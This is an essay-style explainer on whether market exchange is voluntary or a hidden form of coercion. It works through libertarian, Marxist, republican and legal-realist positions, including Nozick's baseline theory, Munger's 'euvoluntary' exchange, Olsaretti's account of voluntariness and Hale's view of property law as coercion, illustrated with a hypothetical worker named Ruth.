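# Is market exchange consensual or a concealed form of coercion?

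## What would make an exchange consensual, and what would make it coerced?

A market exchange is a trade of goods, services or labour, usually for money, that each party makes out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) contrasts it with the gift, which people give to build a relationship. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have long disagreed about whether such trades are free. They have argued most about wage labour, because workers agree to take their jobs but many would suffer badly without one. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson held that workers without capital have no choice about selling their labour and are therefore coerced. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that even a worker who must work or starve works voluntarily, provided that everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage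 Offers*, finds both a factual disagreement about whether workers really lack other ways to live and a conceptual one about whether lacking them would make the wage bargain coerced. Evidence about wages and vacancies can help show whether workers are coerced only given a definition of coercion.

### One worker in three situations

Suppose a robber with a knife demands a week's wages from a worker named Ruth, and she hands them over.

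Suppose instead that Ruth lives in a company town, where a single firm does all the hiring. The firm offers her a job in a mine whose roof often collapses. She has no savings and no means of moving away, and she takes the job.

Suppose, finally, that Ruth's town has many employers and the state pays the unemployed enough for rent and food. Several firms offer her work and she picks one.

In every case, Ruth says yes after weighing what would happen if she said no. Almost everyone agrees that the robber coerces her. Few people, apart from some critics of capitalism, would say she is coerced in the town with many employers. People disagree most about the company town, and most of the concepts below are meant to explain why.

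### What consent does, and what defeats it

Consent makes it permissible to do things to someone that would otherwise wrong them. A surgeon who cuts into a patient commits assault unless the patient has agreed to it. In the same way, Ruth's agreement turns the taking of her money into a sale and the use of her working day into employment. If she signs a contract, her agreement also commits her to doing things later, even if she no longer wants to.

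A yes does not always have this effect. Force can defeat consent, whether someone moves Ruth's hand to sign the contract or threatens to break her hand unless she signs. Kiener's *Coercion* calls the first physical coercion, which acts on the body, and the second volitional coercion, which arranges a person's situation so that she must act in a certain way to avoid harm. Deception can also defeat consent. If the firm hides the mine's accident record, Ruth has agreed to a safer job than the one she gets. Incapacity can too, as when the signer is delirious or a small child. John Stuart Mill thought that freedom of contract for children was only another name for freedom to coerce them.

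Philosophers and legal theorists disagree about how much force it takes to invalidate consent. Thomas Hobbes thought that covenants made out of fear were valid. Few people now go that far, but consent can still be valid when the threat is real. Kiener points out that if someone threatens to break Ruth's windows unless she signs, she may have other ways to escape the threat, or she can claim compensation if he carries it out. The same threat may still count as a wrongful interference with her. The legal theorist Mitchell Berman denies that one concept of coercion serves every purpose, because the facts that make a threat wrongful may differ from those that void a contract or excuse a crime.

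### Threats, offers and the baseline

Nozick's essay "Coercion", published in 1969, set the terms of the modern debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his conditions as follows. P coerces Q into not doing A when:

- P aims to keep Q from doing A;
- P tells Q that, if she does A, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less attractive to her than not doing it;
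- Q finds this credible;
- Q does not do A, and part of her reason is to make that consequence less likely.

The robber meets every condition, where A is Ruth keeping her wages. If Ruth had thought the knife was a toy and given him the money out of pity, he would not have coerced her, because the threat would not have been one of her reasons.

Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings, using the case of an employer that announces the plant will close if the staff vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on the essay, sets out three variants. The employer makes a threat if it would rather stay open but commits itself to closing in order to deter the vote. It gives a warning if it would prefer to close after such a vote and speaks only to inform the staff. If it would prefer to close but speaks in order to deter the vote, the classification is disputed.

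It is harder to tell threats from offers, because the two have the same form. A robber will hurt Ruth if and only if she keeps her money, and a shop will withhold a coat if and only if she keeps her money. A robber and a company selling a life-saving drug could both say "your money or your life." A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less would leave her worse off than a baseline, the situation used for comparison, and an offer if it would not. Ruth normally keeps her money and nobody stabs her, so the robber is making a threat. She doesn't normally get a free coat, so the shop is making an offer.

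Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", where "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what people ought to do. In his best-known example, the two meanings give different answers. An owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs a task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since the slave gains by it, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody may beat him at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat. An addict whose supplier suddenly demands an unpleasant errand on top of the usual $20 prefers the ordinary course of events, in which he just buys his dose, so for him the new demand is also a threat.

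Michael Gorr asked why this rule lets preferences matter only when the two baselines differ. But if preferences always decided the baseline, an employer who dismissed idle staff would be coercing them, since they would rather be paid for doing nothing. Harry Frankfurt objected instead to the baseline of usual conduct, because it turns every price rise into a threat. Zimmerman replies that a customer who can get a better price elsewhere has received only an unattractive proposal, whatever the seller used to charge.

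Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) gave the moral baseline its most influential defence. Wertheimer argues that a proposal is coercive when two conditions hold. The proposer says that, if the recipient refuses, he will leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Wertheimer also recognised other baselines. The handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) lists a statistical one (what will predictably happen without the proposal), a moral one (what the recipient has a right to) and a phenomenological one (how the situation looks to the recipient). It applies them to a man who will pull a drowning swimmer from the water for $10,000. By the statistical baseline this is an offer, because the swimmer would otherwise drown, but by the moral baseline it is a threat if the man has a duty to rescue him, because he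 is charging for something he already owes.

The company town works the same way. Without the job, Ruth will have no wage and soon no food, so on the statistical baseline the firm is making her a valuable offer. If the firm owes the people of the town safe work, or relief when there is none, then on the moral baseline the same proposal is a threat to leave her with less than her due unless she goes down the mine. If the firm owes her nothing, the proposal is an offer on the moral baseline too. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the town and still disagree about whether the firm threatens Ruth, because they disagree about what it owes her.

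### Should the definition of coercion contain a moral judgement?

A moralised definition of coercion already contains a judgement about rights or wrongs, as Wertheimer's does. A non-moralised definition does without one.

Two cases in Garnett's *Coercion* (2018), adapted from Wertheimer, show the appeal of moralised definitions of coercion. A private pharmacist charges $50 for a medicine that a customer urgently needs and can easily afford. A public pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the medicine free, demands $50 for himself. Both customers must choose between paying and going without, yet only the second could reasonably demand his money back on the ground that he was coerced. The obvious difference is that he had a right to the medicine. Moralised definitions also distinguish an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" from one who says "do your work or I will fire you".

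Accounts that define coercion as a violation of rights deal less well with legitimate force. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, but does not wrong him. Zimmerman's deeper complaint is that, on this definition, the old quarrel over wage labour was never about freedom. We would first have to settle whether capitalist property is just, and deciding whether wage labour is coercive would then add nothing.

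His alternative keeps the statistical baseline and allows that some offers coerce. He proposes that an offer is coercive when the recipient would much prefer a different, feasible starting point and the person making the offer actively keeps her from it. In his example, factory owner A kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach and offers him a miserable job the next day. B, who owns the island's only other factory, finds the man first and offers him an equally bad job. Both exploit him, but only A coerces him. Zimmerman extends the test to markets. A dealer who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick customer an outrageous price coerces her, while a dealer whose stock happens to be the last in the world only exploits her. By this test, the firm's offer in the company town is coercive if it closed the road and drove out its rivals, but not if it came to a poor valley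 where nobody else wanted to invest.

This probably does not keep morality out altogether. Zimmerman considers a man who steals one of P's many cars and makes his living with it for years, until P takes it back and offers to return it if he does an unpleasant task. P has removed the man from a position he strongly prefers, just as a thief would have done, and Zimmerman admits that he is unsure whether P's offer is coercive. Any farmer who fences a field also prevents other people from living off it. It is hard to say that the kidnapper coerces and the farmer does not without mentioning what each had a right to do.

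According to Kiener, defenders of non-moralised accounts often concede a further problem, that these accounts cannot directly explain when coercion voids consent. Garnett responds by distinguishing two senses of coercion. He accepts a moralised definition for deciding whether someone acted wrongly or whether a contract binds. But people also call a life coerced when they mean that it goes worse because other people's wills direct it, and he thinks this sense requires no judgement about rights. A destitute man who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below its market price, to a buyer who did nothing to make him poor may still have been coerced in this second sense, even if no one violated his rights. The distinction is useful in the dispute about markets because it lets a person hold that a labour contract is valid and that there is something bad about having to sign it.

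### Coerced, forced, exploited, dominated

In everyday speech, people mix up coercion with other complaints about an exchange. Coercion is something that someone does to you, as the robber does to Ruth. According to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that only a person or group can coerce, and that circumstances alone cannot.

A person is forced to do something when she has no acceptable alternative, whatever the cause. If a storm washes Ruth onto an island where she must fish or starve, she is forced to fish, but nobody has coerced her.

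Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position. For example, a passer-by could easily and safely save a drowning man, but demands his life savings for the rescue. The passer-by did not push him in, and the bargain leaves the drowning man better off, but its terms are grossly unfair. Some philosophers would call this coercion. Joan McGregor argues that a party with superior bargaining power coerces a weaker party when the weaker party depends on him, he can influence whether some serious evil befalls them, and he takes advantage of that.

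In the sense popularized by the philosopher Philip Pettit, one person dominates another when he has unchecked power to interfere with her, whether or not he uses it. If the manager in the company town can dismiss Ruth and evict her from her house for any reason or none, he dominates her, even if he likes her and has never raised his voice.

### The outside option

Economists analyze these situations using the outside option, the best a person can get if she refuses or leaves the exchange. Ruth's outside option is a knife wound when she faces the robber, hunger in the company town, and the next-best job or unemployment pay in the town with many employers. On the statistical baseline, a threat makes the outside option worse than it was, while an offer leaves it unchanged and adds something better.

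Zimmerman gives a simple measure of the pressure involved. Let A now stand for the act that P demands and T for the consequence that he threatens. P coerces Q only if

u(A and not T) − u(not A and T) ≥ n,

where u is the value of an outcome to Q and n is a threshold. The left side is what refusal would cost her. Zimmerman doubts that anyone can say precisely where the threshold lies: a demand for $199 on pain of having ink thrown over a $200 blazer leaves him without a clear intuition.

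Having a lot to lose by refusing an offer does not by itself make the exchange coerced, and he does not claim that it does. If a firm offered Ruth ten times the going wage in the town with many employers, she would lose a great deal by refusing, but she could still live decently. Whether she is forced depends on how good her outside option is in itself. Whether someone coerces her also depends on how that option came to be so bad, or on what that person owes her.

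### The positions in dispute

Libertarians hold that an exchange is voluntary when each party agrees to it and nobody violated anyone's rights to secure the agreement. The American legal realists of the early twentieth century held that property law is itself a form of coercion, because it uses the state's force to let owners withhold what others need. Marx argued that the pressure of economic need, which he called "dull compulsion", forces workers who own no means of production to sell their labour to some employer. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that each worker might be free to leave the working class even though workers as a group are not. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis maintain that an employer can hold power over workers who are free to quit, so long as losing the job would leave them worse off. Republican philosophers such as Pettit object to unchecked power over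 another person, even where it arises from trades that everyone accepted.

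## Why do libertarians call market exchange voluntary?

Libertarians hold that people own themselves and whatever property they have justly acquired, and that nobody may take either without their consent. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known modern statement of this view, argues that any distribution of wealth, however unequal, is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. Voluntary exchange is the most important of those steps, so if Ruth's bargain with the mine is not voluntary, it cannot help justify the firm's profits. Nozick knew that many readers would doubt whether a worker with only bad options accepts a wage voluntarily, and he responded with an example about marriage.

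### Twenty-six couples

For Nozick, whether a choice is voluntary depends on what limits the person's alternatives. If nature limits them, her choice is still voluntary. A person who would rather fly somewhere unaided, for example, can still walk there voluntarily. If other people's actions limit them, her choice is non-voluntary only if those people had no right to act as they did.

Nozick then imagines 26 women, A to Z, and 26 men, A′ to Z′, who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each member of the opposite sex is. A and A′ choose each other. B would have preferred A′, and B′ would have preferred A, but those two are already married, so B marries B′. Each couple down the alphabet has fewer options than the one before, until Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single. Both would have preferred any of the other 25 possible partners. Nozick holds that they still marry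 voluntarily, since everyone else was entitled to choose a spouse.

Nozick next puts a worker in Z's place. Z must work or starve, because the choices of A to Y have left him no other option. In Nozick's view, Z still works voluntarily if each person from A to Y acted voluntarily and within their rights, given the options left by those before them. He also asks, in passing, whether someone on a desert island who must work to survive does so voluntarily, and he evidently expects the reader to say yes.

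The marriage story shows that a choice can be voluntary even though other people have removed the options the chooser liked best, but not that it can be voluntary when every other option is terrible. Z may find Z′ disappointing, but she can stay single and live. The story is also persuasive partly because nobody has a claim to another person's hand in marriage, whereas many people think the hungry do have a claim to some of what others own.

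Nozick's conclusion also depends on the other people having acted within their rights. If A got his land by driving Z's grandparents off it, A did not, and the argument gives no reason to call Z's choice voluntary. Much existing property has conquest or theft somewhere in its history. Nozick accepted that past injustice should be rectified, so his argument defends an ideal market more directly than any existing one.

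### Refusing to trade

The economist Murray Rothbard has a simpler definition of coercion. In *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, a chapter of his book *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), he defines it as the invasive use or threat of physical violence against someone's person or just property. By this definition, an employer who dismisses a worker has only stopped trading with her. Rothbard describes economic power as the right to refuse an exchange, which the worker has too. He also denies that hunger makes her unfree, and blames nature if people are "free to starve". In *Man, Economy, and State*, he points to Robinson Crusoe, who is absolutely free on his island but may still be about to starve.

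Rothbard also challenges anyone who thinks that refusing to trade can be coercive. Suppose A refuses to trade with B, and B pulls a gun to make him. Rothbard thinks B must be either an aggressor or defending himself against A's economic power, with no middle position. He argues that people who take the second view must allow force against every refusal, including a worker's refusal to work. But someone can hold that only a few refusals are coercive, and can also deny that the victim of a coercive refusal may respond with a gun. Rothbard's stronger point is that anyone who wants the state to correct economic power wants it to use force against people who have used none.

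Milton Friedman relied on competition instead. He wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that exchange is truly voluntary "only when nearly equivalent alternatives exist". Friedman argued that a worker is safe from coercion by her employer because she can work for others, just as a customer can go to another shop. Economists can check whether such alternatives exist, which makes his test easier to apply than Nozick's. Ruth's job in the company town is voluntary by Nozick's test if the firm and everyone else respected her rights, but not by Friedman's, because there is no one else to hire her. In its summary of his lecture *Who Protects the Worker?*, the Free to Choose Network acknowledges that workers with one possible employer, or none, have very little protection.

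Macpherson's critique of Friedman, *Elegant Tombstones*, argues that trade is strictly voluntary only if people are free to avoid exchange altogether, not just to turn down a particular exchange. Friedman starts from a simple economy of households that can each live on what they produce, so they trade only when they gain by it. Most workers have no land or capital and cannot live that way. In the town with many employers, Ruth can leave any boss but may still need to work for one. Cohen later developed this point into an argument about workers as a group.

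A libertarian can reply that Crusoe cannot stop working either. That is true, but Crusoe can fish without anyone's permission, whereas Ruth needs an owner's permission to use a mine, a field or a workshop. If this difference matters, it must be because of how property works, which we cannot learn from Crusoe's hunger.

### The only spring in the desert

The economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that ordinary market terms do not coerce. For Hayek, coercion means making someone serve another's will by threatening harm. He thought a famous painter does not coerce me by refusing to paint my portrait for less than a huge fee, and a hostess does not coerce me by inviting me only if I dress properly. But he made an exception for cases like an oasis where people settle expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. If all but one spring dries up,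 they must do whatever its owner demands or die, which Hayek called "a clear case of coercion".

Given what Hayek said elsewhere, it is hard to see why he thought the spring's owner coerces the settlers at the oasis, since the owner did not dry up the other spring. The libertarian Ronald Hamowy also complained, in his critique of Hayek's concept of freedom, that Hayek's test would make ordinary invitations coercive. His example is a guest who cares desperately about his social standing and is invited to a dinner party on condition that he washes all the silver and china. In a reply reprinted in 1981, Hayek answered that coercion must also leave the victim worse off than he would have been without the coercer's action. This answers the dinner party example fairly well, although Hamowy was not satisfied. But the settlers are better off with an extortionate owner than they would be with no spring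 at all.

Hayek kept the exception anyway and added another for the only doctor who can perform an urgent operation. He wrote that people regard such services as "rights to be counted upon", so refusing them except on unusual terms harmfully changes their situation. He wanted the law to require the owner and the doctor to help, even without payment if the person in danger could not pay.

Hayek concedes a lot here, because he accepts that an owner can coerce people without violence or fraud, merely by setting terms for the use of his property. His moral baseline is also like Wertheimer's, since the owner's demand is a threat only because he owes the settlers water. A man who will starve unless he takes the one job on offer may reasonably ask why nobody owes him anything. Hayek denies that this man is coerced, even if he is "at the mercy" of the only employer willing to hire him. But he also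 says that the manager of a mining town may be able to tyrannise a worker he dislikes, and that when unemployment is acute, an employer can use the threat of dismissal to demand things that weren't in the contract.

Perhaps Hayek thinks that low pay is not coercive, but that controlling someone's life by exploiting her need is. On that reading, the company in Ruth's town does not coerce her by paying badly, but it would if it made her attend the manager's church to keep her job. This fits his preferred remedy for monopoly, making the owner charge everyone the same price so that he cannot use the water to command particular people. That remedy would not help a settler who cannot afford the common price. An article from the Mises Institute, a libertarian research organisation, discusses the argument that people need a guaranteed minimum of resources to enjoy Hayek's kind of freedom. The article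 suggests that Hayek might well have agreed, but it rejects such redistribution, as Rothbard does.

Rothbard rejected the exception too. He argued that the owner did not poison the other springs, so he may charge what he likes or refuse to sell. The only doctor in a town with an epidemic may likewise name his price or leave, since forcing him to treat people would enslave him. This position is consistent, but many libertarians, including Nozick, do not go so far. Nozick adapted a proviso from John Locke, who required people who claim natural resources to leave "enough, and as good" for others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Nozick took this to mean that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he pleases, even if the others dried up through no fault of his. An owner who does so exceeds his rights, and by Nozick's test his customers may not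 be buying voluntarily.

### Munger's "euvoluntary" exchange

Michael Munger, a political scientist at Duke University, defends markets without claiming that every market exchange is truly voluntary. He calls that claim "ridiculous" in a book review published by the Independent Institute, and says that circumstances can coerce. Munger had in mind cases like one from the philosopher Michael Sandel, in which a peasant sells a kidney to feed his starving family. For trades free of this problem he coined the word "euvoluntary", meaning truly voluntary. His post *A Libertarian Mungerfesto, Part III* (2013), on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, gives six conditions:

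- the parties own what they are trading;
- they are legally and practically able to transfer it;
- there is no fraud, addiction or similar compulsion;
- the trade does not impose serious uncompensated costs on other people;
- nobody threatens violence or other aggression to bring the trade about;
- neither party trades out of dire necessity or has enough bargaining power to impose an unconscionable price.

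A trade that meets all but the last condition is voluntary but not euvoluntary. In a 2010 post on his blog, *Mungowitz End*, Munger measures economic power by the gap between how the two sides would fare if they made no deal. A grocer who asks $1,000 for a bottle of water has hardly any power over a shopper who can go next door, but he would have a great deal over the same shopper dying of thirst in a desert.

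Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, make this more exact. Let d_w be the value of the weaker party's outside option and d_s the value of the stronger party's. The stronger party has unconscionable bargaining power when

d_s − d_w > T(d_w),

where T is a threshold that falls as the weaker party's need gets worse. Two starving farmers who swap grain for beans are both in dire need, but since neither is much better placed than the other, neither can dictate terms. In Guzmán and Munger's version of the kidney case, the buyer is a rich woman whose husband has already offered her one of his own kidneys. She can walk away and the peasant cannot. They leave the height of T to the reader's moral views. A radical libertarian could set it infinitely high, so that every voluntary trade would count as euvoluntary, while a radical egalitarian could set it at zero, so that virtually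 none would.

Munger nevertheless argues in *Euvoluntary or Not, Exchange Is Just* (2011) that people should usually be free to make trades that are not euvoluntary. Banning the kidney sale leaves the peasant's family hungry, which is the situation that made the sale look wrong. In a later piece on sweatshops, published by the American Institute for Economic Research, he similarly argues that an exchange can fail his conditions and still benefit the party who is worse off.

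### If you may refuse to trade, how can trading be wrong?

Munger's argument rests on the non-worseness claim. Suppose A has a right not to trade with B, and trading leaves B no worse off than not trading. Then A cannot do anything seriously wrong by trading, even on unfair terms. If the mining firm may stay out of Ruth's valley, it would be strange if it wronged her by coming and offering her a job she prefers to having none. Munger takes his wording of the claim from the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, who drew the idea from Wertheimer and in 2026 criticised the libertarian position on voluntariness.

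The claim does not apply where A has a duty to help, because then A has no right to walk away. Hayek could condemn the owner of the spring on this ground. But the claim is doubtful even where A has no such duty. Nobody has to open a restaurant, but an owner who charges black customers double wrongs them, even if they would rather pay double than go without a meal. He was free not to open the restaurant, but it does not follow that he may treat customers in any way that is better for them than having no restaurant. A defender could say that the wrong is the insult and not the price, but she would then have to explain why taking advantage of someone's hunger is not also an insult.

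Guzmán and Munger would let the peasant sell his kidney, but they forbid the buyer to use her unconscionable power except to avoid a loss. She should bargain as if he had a better outside option. They trace the idea to an unpublished note by Locke about a ship that has lost all its anchors and meets another with one to spare. Locke thought the second ship should charge what it would charge a ship not in distress.

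The limit helps with Munger's best example, *Post v. Jones* (1856). An American whaling ship, the *Richmond*, ran aground on dangerous rocks, and the crews who came to help negotiated a deal that gave them all its oil. They later sold the oil for far more than a normal salvage fee, and the courts refused to uphold the deal. Munger objects that captains who expect such rulings may sail past the next wreck. That is a good reason not to set salvage fees too low, but it doesn't justify enforcing whatever a stranded crew will sign, because a fee that more than covers the danger and trouble of a rescue should still bring rescuers.

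Even if the non-worseness claim is true, it does not make these trades voluntary. The kidney sale may be permissible because it helps the peasant, but he may still have had no real choice. Guzmán and Munger made the same point in an earlier paper on Locke's note, *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange*, where they wrote that a person who trades to escape death by hunger "is still coerced". Their argument gives libertarians a reason to keep such trades legal, but libertarians have to return to rights to call the trades voluntary.

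### Cohen's prisoner

G. A. Cohen rejected the view that people force someone only when they act beyond their rights. If a court rightly convicts a man and locks him up, the jailers are entitled to keep him in prison, but he is still forced to stay there. In the same way, Cohen argued, workers may be forced to take jobs even if the owners of capital are fully entitled to everything they own.

A libertarian might reply that Nozick was talking about choices, and that a man behind a locked door has none. But if the man served his sentence at home with the door open, and stayed in only because the police would arrest him for leaving, he would have a choice, but his staying would be no more voluntary than before.

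Rothbard has a better answer because he distinguishes aggressive from defensive violence, so he can say that the state uses real force on the prisoner, but justly. But if people can force someone while acting within their rights, Nozick cannot infer that Z works voluntarily from the fact that everyone acted within their rights. The libertarian could still reserve "voluntary" for binding consent and admit that a voluntary worker may also be a forced one, but this would not contradict Cohen.

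Libertarians let their view of what is right decide what they call coercive, and so do other people. In a 2007 debate at *Cato Unbound*, the economist Daniel Klein reported a poll of economists in which more than half of those who favoured a minimum wage generally did not think it coercive, although the state enforces it with penalties. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy replied that people disagree about the word along political lines, and that there is no right answer to whether a labour contract that pays less than the minimum wage, or the law against it, is coercive.

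### Desert City and Wired City

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti thinks that at least the question of voluntariness has a right answer, and that Nozick missed it by confusing voluntariness with freedom. She uses her two best-known examples to distinguish the two.

Daisy lives in Desert City, in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave and would like to, but she stays because she knows she would die on the way. Wendy lives in Wired City, which has an electrified fence around it. She is not free to leave, but she has no wish to because the city has everything she could want.

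Olsaretti says that Wendy stays voluntarily and Daisy does not. Nozick seems committed to the reverse. Only nature keeps Daisy from leaving, so he must call her choice to stay voluntary. If whoever built the fence had no right to do it, Nozick's test gives him reason to call Wendy's choice non-voluntary, even though the fence is not why she stays.

Olsaretti concludes that whether a choice is voluntary depends on why the person makes it. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, reports her definition: a person chooses non-voluntarily exactly when she chooses as she does because she thinks she has no acceptable alternative. Acceptability is objective, and an alternative that would leave someone without food, water or shelter is unacceptable. But the person may be wrong about which alternatives she has, and a choice she makes because she mistakenly thinks she would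 otherwise starve is still non-voluntary. Ruth takes the mining job non-voluntarily if she takes it to avoid hunger, but voluntarily if she takes it because she loves mining and would have picked that job in any town, even though she would have starved without it.

A libertarian can reply that the definition describes Daisy's predicament well but does not show that anyone has wronged her. That seems right, and Olsaretti does not need to deny it. She argues that libertarians, who themselves think people should come under obligations only by voluntary choice, should therefore support a safety net and market regulation so that everyone has acceptable options.

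Bornschein replies that libertarians could accept Olsaretti's definition and still reject a tax-funded safety net. Their principle limits when we may interfere with people, and taxing someone interferes with her, while letting someone starve, however appalling, does not. Olsaretti could say that citizens who pay out of a sense of justice pay voluntarily, but Bornschein answers that the state would then not need penalties to collect the money. He also points out that a worker who can quit at any time has taken on no obligation to keep working, so her job does not breach the principle even if she took it to avoid starving.

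The change would be that courts could no longer enforce agreements that people made because they had no acceptable alternative. Bornschein thinks this would hurt the poor most. Suppose Ruth and her co-workers form a union and win a contract with better pay, safer conditions and compulsory union dues. Ruth would not be bound to pay the dues, because she had no acceptable alternative to the job. Very poor people would also find it harder to borrow or trade if courts would not enforce their promises. These are good reasons to doubt that Olsaretti's definition leads libertarians to the welfare state, but they do not show that Ruth's choice was voluntary, and Bornschein does not try to show it.

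Gordon Barnes objects that an offer can be just even when the person who accepts it has no acceptable alternative. Suppose you are lost in a desert, and I know the way out and let you follow me. You have to follow me or die, but I have done you no injustice. Olsaretti agrees about this case. But if I will guide you only if you sign a contract to work for me for ten years at subsistence wages, she says, I am "intentionally and avoidably contributing" to your being forced. Bornschein doubts this, since you lack an acceptable alternative only because you are lost, and I did not cause that. He is right that you need a guide because you are lost, but you need to sign the contract only because I made it a condition of guiding you, and I could have led you out without it.

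## Does the law of property make every market exchange coercive?

Libertarians who call a trade voluntary because it violated nobody's rights mostly mean property rights. Robert Hale, a legal realist at Columbia University, thought that owners use those rights to coerce people. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and leave most other economic decisions to private bargains. Hale argued that even under this scheme, both the state and other people would coerce individuals.

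### Hale's argument

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To own something is to have a right to exclude other people from it, even if they would use it peacefully.
2. The state enforces this right, with force if necessary.
3. The owner can let people in on whatever terms he chooses.
4. People who own too little to live on must accept some owner's terms, because everything they could eat, farm or work with belongs to somebody.
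5. The law of property therefore coerces them into working for owners.
6. Workers and customers can withhold their labour and money, which owners want, so they coerce owners in return.
7. What each person earns depends on how much coercive power he has relative to everyone else.

If Ruth climbs through the open window of an empty factory and falls asleep, the police can remove her even though she has used no force on anyone. So a government that protects property does more than stop people from using force against owners, contrary to what Carver thought.

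The third step covers small purchases as well as jobs. Hale noted that someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts does what the owner wants in order to avoid something he likes less, such as going without peanuts. A worker who takes a disagreeable job at a low wage does the same, although her alternative may be starvation. The law forbids a penniless worker to eat any loaf without its owner's permission, although no law forbids her to eat. She also needs the owners' permission to use the land and equipment she would need to support herself.

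This is a good reply to Rothbard, who blamed nature for leaving workers "free to starve". Nature makes Ruth hungry, but in a town with a full bakery, the baker and the police keep her from the bread. Rothbard could answer that without property there would be no bakery. That may justify the law, but it doesn't show that the law isn't coercive. Hale similarly argued that providing a useful service helps to show that owners deserve their income, but not that they collect it without coercion.

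The sixth step is that "income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons", as Hale put it. An employer has to pay his workers enough to keep them fit for work, just as he has to feed his horses. If he pays more, it is out of generosity or because he fears that they will leave, and Hale thought that in the second case he was giving in to a threat. Carver had explained incomes by productivity. Hale replied that economists measure a worker's productivity by how much output would fall if a marginal worker replaced her, and that this also measures the damage she can threaten to do.

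### Coercion without blame

Hale insisted that calling an act coercive is "not by any means to condemn it". He illustrated his reason for avoiding a moralised definition with a driver who tells a pedestrian, "Pay me a thousand dollars", and promises in return to take care not to hit him. Like a shopkeeper, the driver is offering to do something helpful for money, but most people would call this a threat because he already has a duty to take care.

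If we therefore define coercion as demanding something in return for not violating a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, and we cannot usefully ask whether a particular one does. Defining it by moral duty also fails, because we would have to decide that a kind of economic pressure is wrong before we could call it coercive. Zimmerman made much the same objection nearly sixty years later.

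Hale also argued that transferring control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would not change the amount of constraint that the state helps to enforce. The officials or the union would decide who may use the machines and on what terms, as the owner had before. In this sense he thought communism was neither more nor less free than Carver's scheme.

### Two uses of the argument

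A century later, *Are Markets Coercive?* (Zwolinski, 2026) describes Hale's admirers on both the left and the right. On the left, the Law and Political Economy movement, whose scholars study how law creates economic power, describes economic life as "a system of mutual coercion". On the right, the conservative writer Sohrab Ahmari uses Hale's essay to argue that market relations are "a naked instance of coercion" and perhaps tyranny. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule cites Hale to support his claim that "power is always conserved", by which he means that markets already contain power before regulators intervene.

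Ahmari mostly uses Hale to condemn markets. He argues that markets are coercive and coercion is bad, so something is wrong with markets. Vermeule and the Law and Political Economy movement mostly use Hale to defend regulation. Suppose the state sets a minimum wage and the mining firm complains of coercion. They can reply that the state was already using force on the firm's side when it kept Ruth off the firm's land and out of its store, and that the new law changes whom the state helps and by how much.

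Hale defended taxes by comparing them to a tram conductor's change. A conductor who gives one passenger $4.95 in change and another five cents seems to be playing favourites, until we learn that the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. A heavy tax on a fortune can likewise look monstrous if we forget that the state's enforcement of property rights helped to produce the fortune. Hale still accepted that many inequalities encourage production and benefit other people. He wanted to argue about them on those grounds, and did not conclude that the state should tax every fortune away.

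Zwolinski argues that coercion cannot be both everywhere and a special objection to markets. This is a serious problem for Ahmari, who says that coercion is inevitable in human affairs and so needs some further reason to call markets tyrannical. It is less serious for the Law and Political Economy movement, whose members, by Zwolinski's own account, use Hale mainly as a preliminary to arguments about equality, democracy and power.

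### Keeping your kidneys

Zwolinski's main objection concerns rights over one's own body. Your right to your kidneys is a right to exclude, the state enforces it, and it leaves other people with fewer options. By Hale's reasoning, you coerce a dying patient if you refuse to give him a kidney, and a woman coerces a man if she refuses to have sex with him. Zwolinski thinks this reduces Hale's argument to absurdity.

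Hale's defenders can say that he used "coercion" without implying blame, so the conclusion sounds odd but accuses nobody. Zwolinski accepts this, but says that Hale's admirers then can't use the concept as they want to: "A word that describes everything condemns nothing." He adds that if redistributing rights never changes the total amount of coercion, Sweden has as much of it as North Korea.

Hale wrote that the law neither creates nor destroys workers' power to withhold their labour, so perhaps his argument applies only to powers that the law creates, such as a landlord's. Zwolinski gives three replies. Hale himself called withholding labour coercion, the law also protects workers' bodies and punishes assault more harshly than trespass, and we can decide which powers are natural only by making a moral judgement. The third reply is weak, because whether an absentee landlord could keep a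 thousand hungry people off his fields without the police is a question of fact. The second is strong, and the history of slavery supports it. Laws that let masters whip enslaved people for refusing to work largely destroyed their power to withhold labour, which Hale said the law does not do.

### What Hale's side can answer

*The Progressive Assault on Laissez Faire* (Fried 1998), the fullest study of Hale's thought, discusses the problem of the body only in an endnote. The note says that almost everyone has a strong intuition that certain basic legal rights should go with bodily integrity. Zwolinski takes its brevity as a sign that Hale's defenders have no solution, but the remark makes sense given what Fried thinks Hale was trying to do.

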